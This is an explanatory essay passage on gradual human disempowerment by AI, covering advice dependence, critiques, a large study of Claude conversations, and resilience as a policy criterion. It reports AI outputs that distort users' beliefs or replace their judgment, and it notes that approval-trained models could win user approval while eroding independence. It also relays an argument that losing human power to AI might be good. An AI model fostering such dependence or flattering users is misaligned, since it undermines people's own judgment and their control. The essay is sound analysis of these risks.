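Advice can also weaken the person who receives it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who repeatedly consults an AI system. It compares what the person could have achieved alone with what they can still achieve by their own choices, judged by their original goals. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person becomes less able to reach those goals without following the advice, even if the goals never change. The model includes the benefits of benevolent advice, so relying on a good adviser can still be worthwhile.

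According to the notes, it is also questionable whether handing decisions to well-aligned AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In a comment on Kulveit (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that announced the paper, Matthew Barnett went further and suggested that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy after the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats mostly lost power to other people, who had good reason to want it. But the disagreement is about the higher-level objective, so analyzing how institutions interact cannot settle it.

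In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both scenarios leave out most of politics and include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People who lose their jobs may organize, vote or riot, and they may do so even before the losses arrive if they expect them, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. These reactions make it less plausible that people will lose power smoothly, but Jedlička expects that the conflict itself could be among the worst disruptions.

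If the loss is gradual, people could also sensibly wait to respond until they understand it better, as long as they can see it happening and still have the power to reverse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that changes in military systems may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. It adds that the idea of gradual loss still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly.

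### What researchers have measured

The largest empirical study so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent what Claude wrote, which a few later regretted.

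Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases together became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its models to win approval could therefore do well by its own criterion while making users less independent, although some users may want to defer.

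Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users did next. They also didn't measure whether any government or company had come to need people less. A study could test that claim by, for example, tracking whether governments become less responsive as they get a smaller share of their revenue from wages. Without such evidence, the argument about institutions rests on history and reasoning about incentives.

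### Resilience as a criterion

Policymakers who can't tell which danger is most likely could judge policies by how well they would help society cope with many different dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization in November that will work partly on this approach, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central.

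A hypothetical example shows how this differs from looking for the most likely disaster. Suppose one route to catastrophe has a 4 percent chance and four others have 1.5 percent each, for a total of about 10 percent. A new safeguard would halve the largest risk, which removes 2 percentage points. Better emergency services and backup systems would cut every risk by a quarter, which removes 2.5 points. An analyst who works only on the most likely route will count only 1 of those 2.5 points and choose the safeguard. If everyone has also overlooked routes that add up to another 4 percent, the emergency services and backups remove 3.5 points and the safeguard still removes 2.

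The backups are the better choice only because they are assumed to help against every risk, which real backups don't. Generators won't stop an engineered virus, and emergency services wouldn't help much against a hostile superintelligence that had planned for them. A government with good evidence of one very large risk should still spend heavily on that risk.

It is less clear than it was whether resilience is still neglected. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* says that people have concrete, ambitious plans for building and aligning AI, with very little discussion of how to prepare society for it.

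Foundation funding also doesn't change each organization's incentives. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Suppose a water company could spend $2 million a year to keep enough trained staff to run its plants by hand. This would prevent an average of $1 million a year in losses to the company and $5 million in losses to its customers. The company should let the staff go if it considers only its own costs and losses, but a regulator who also counted customers' losses would make it keep the staff.

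The regulator would need to measure resilience, and a poor measure could mislead it as badly as any other poor criterion. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to the risks of advanced AI. If an indicator counted emergency plans, for instance, agencies could raise their scores by writing plans that nobody practiced.

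Fast recovery is also little evidence against gradual disempowerment. A country might restore electricity within an hour of every attack because AI systems run its grid and emergency services, and depend on those systems more after each success. A measure of resilience that covered this danger would have to include whether people could still take decisions back from AI systems. For example, it might include whether officials could write a budget without AI and whether voters could make them change it.
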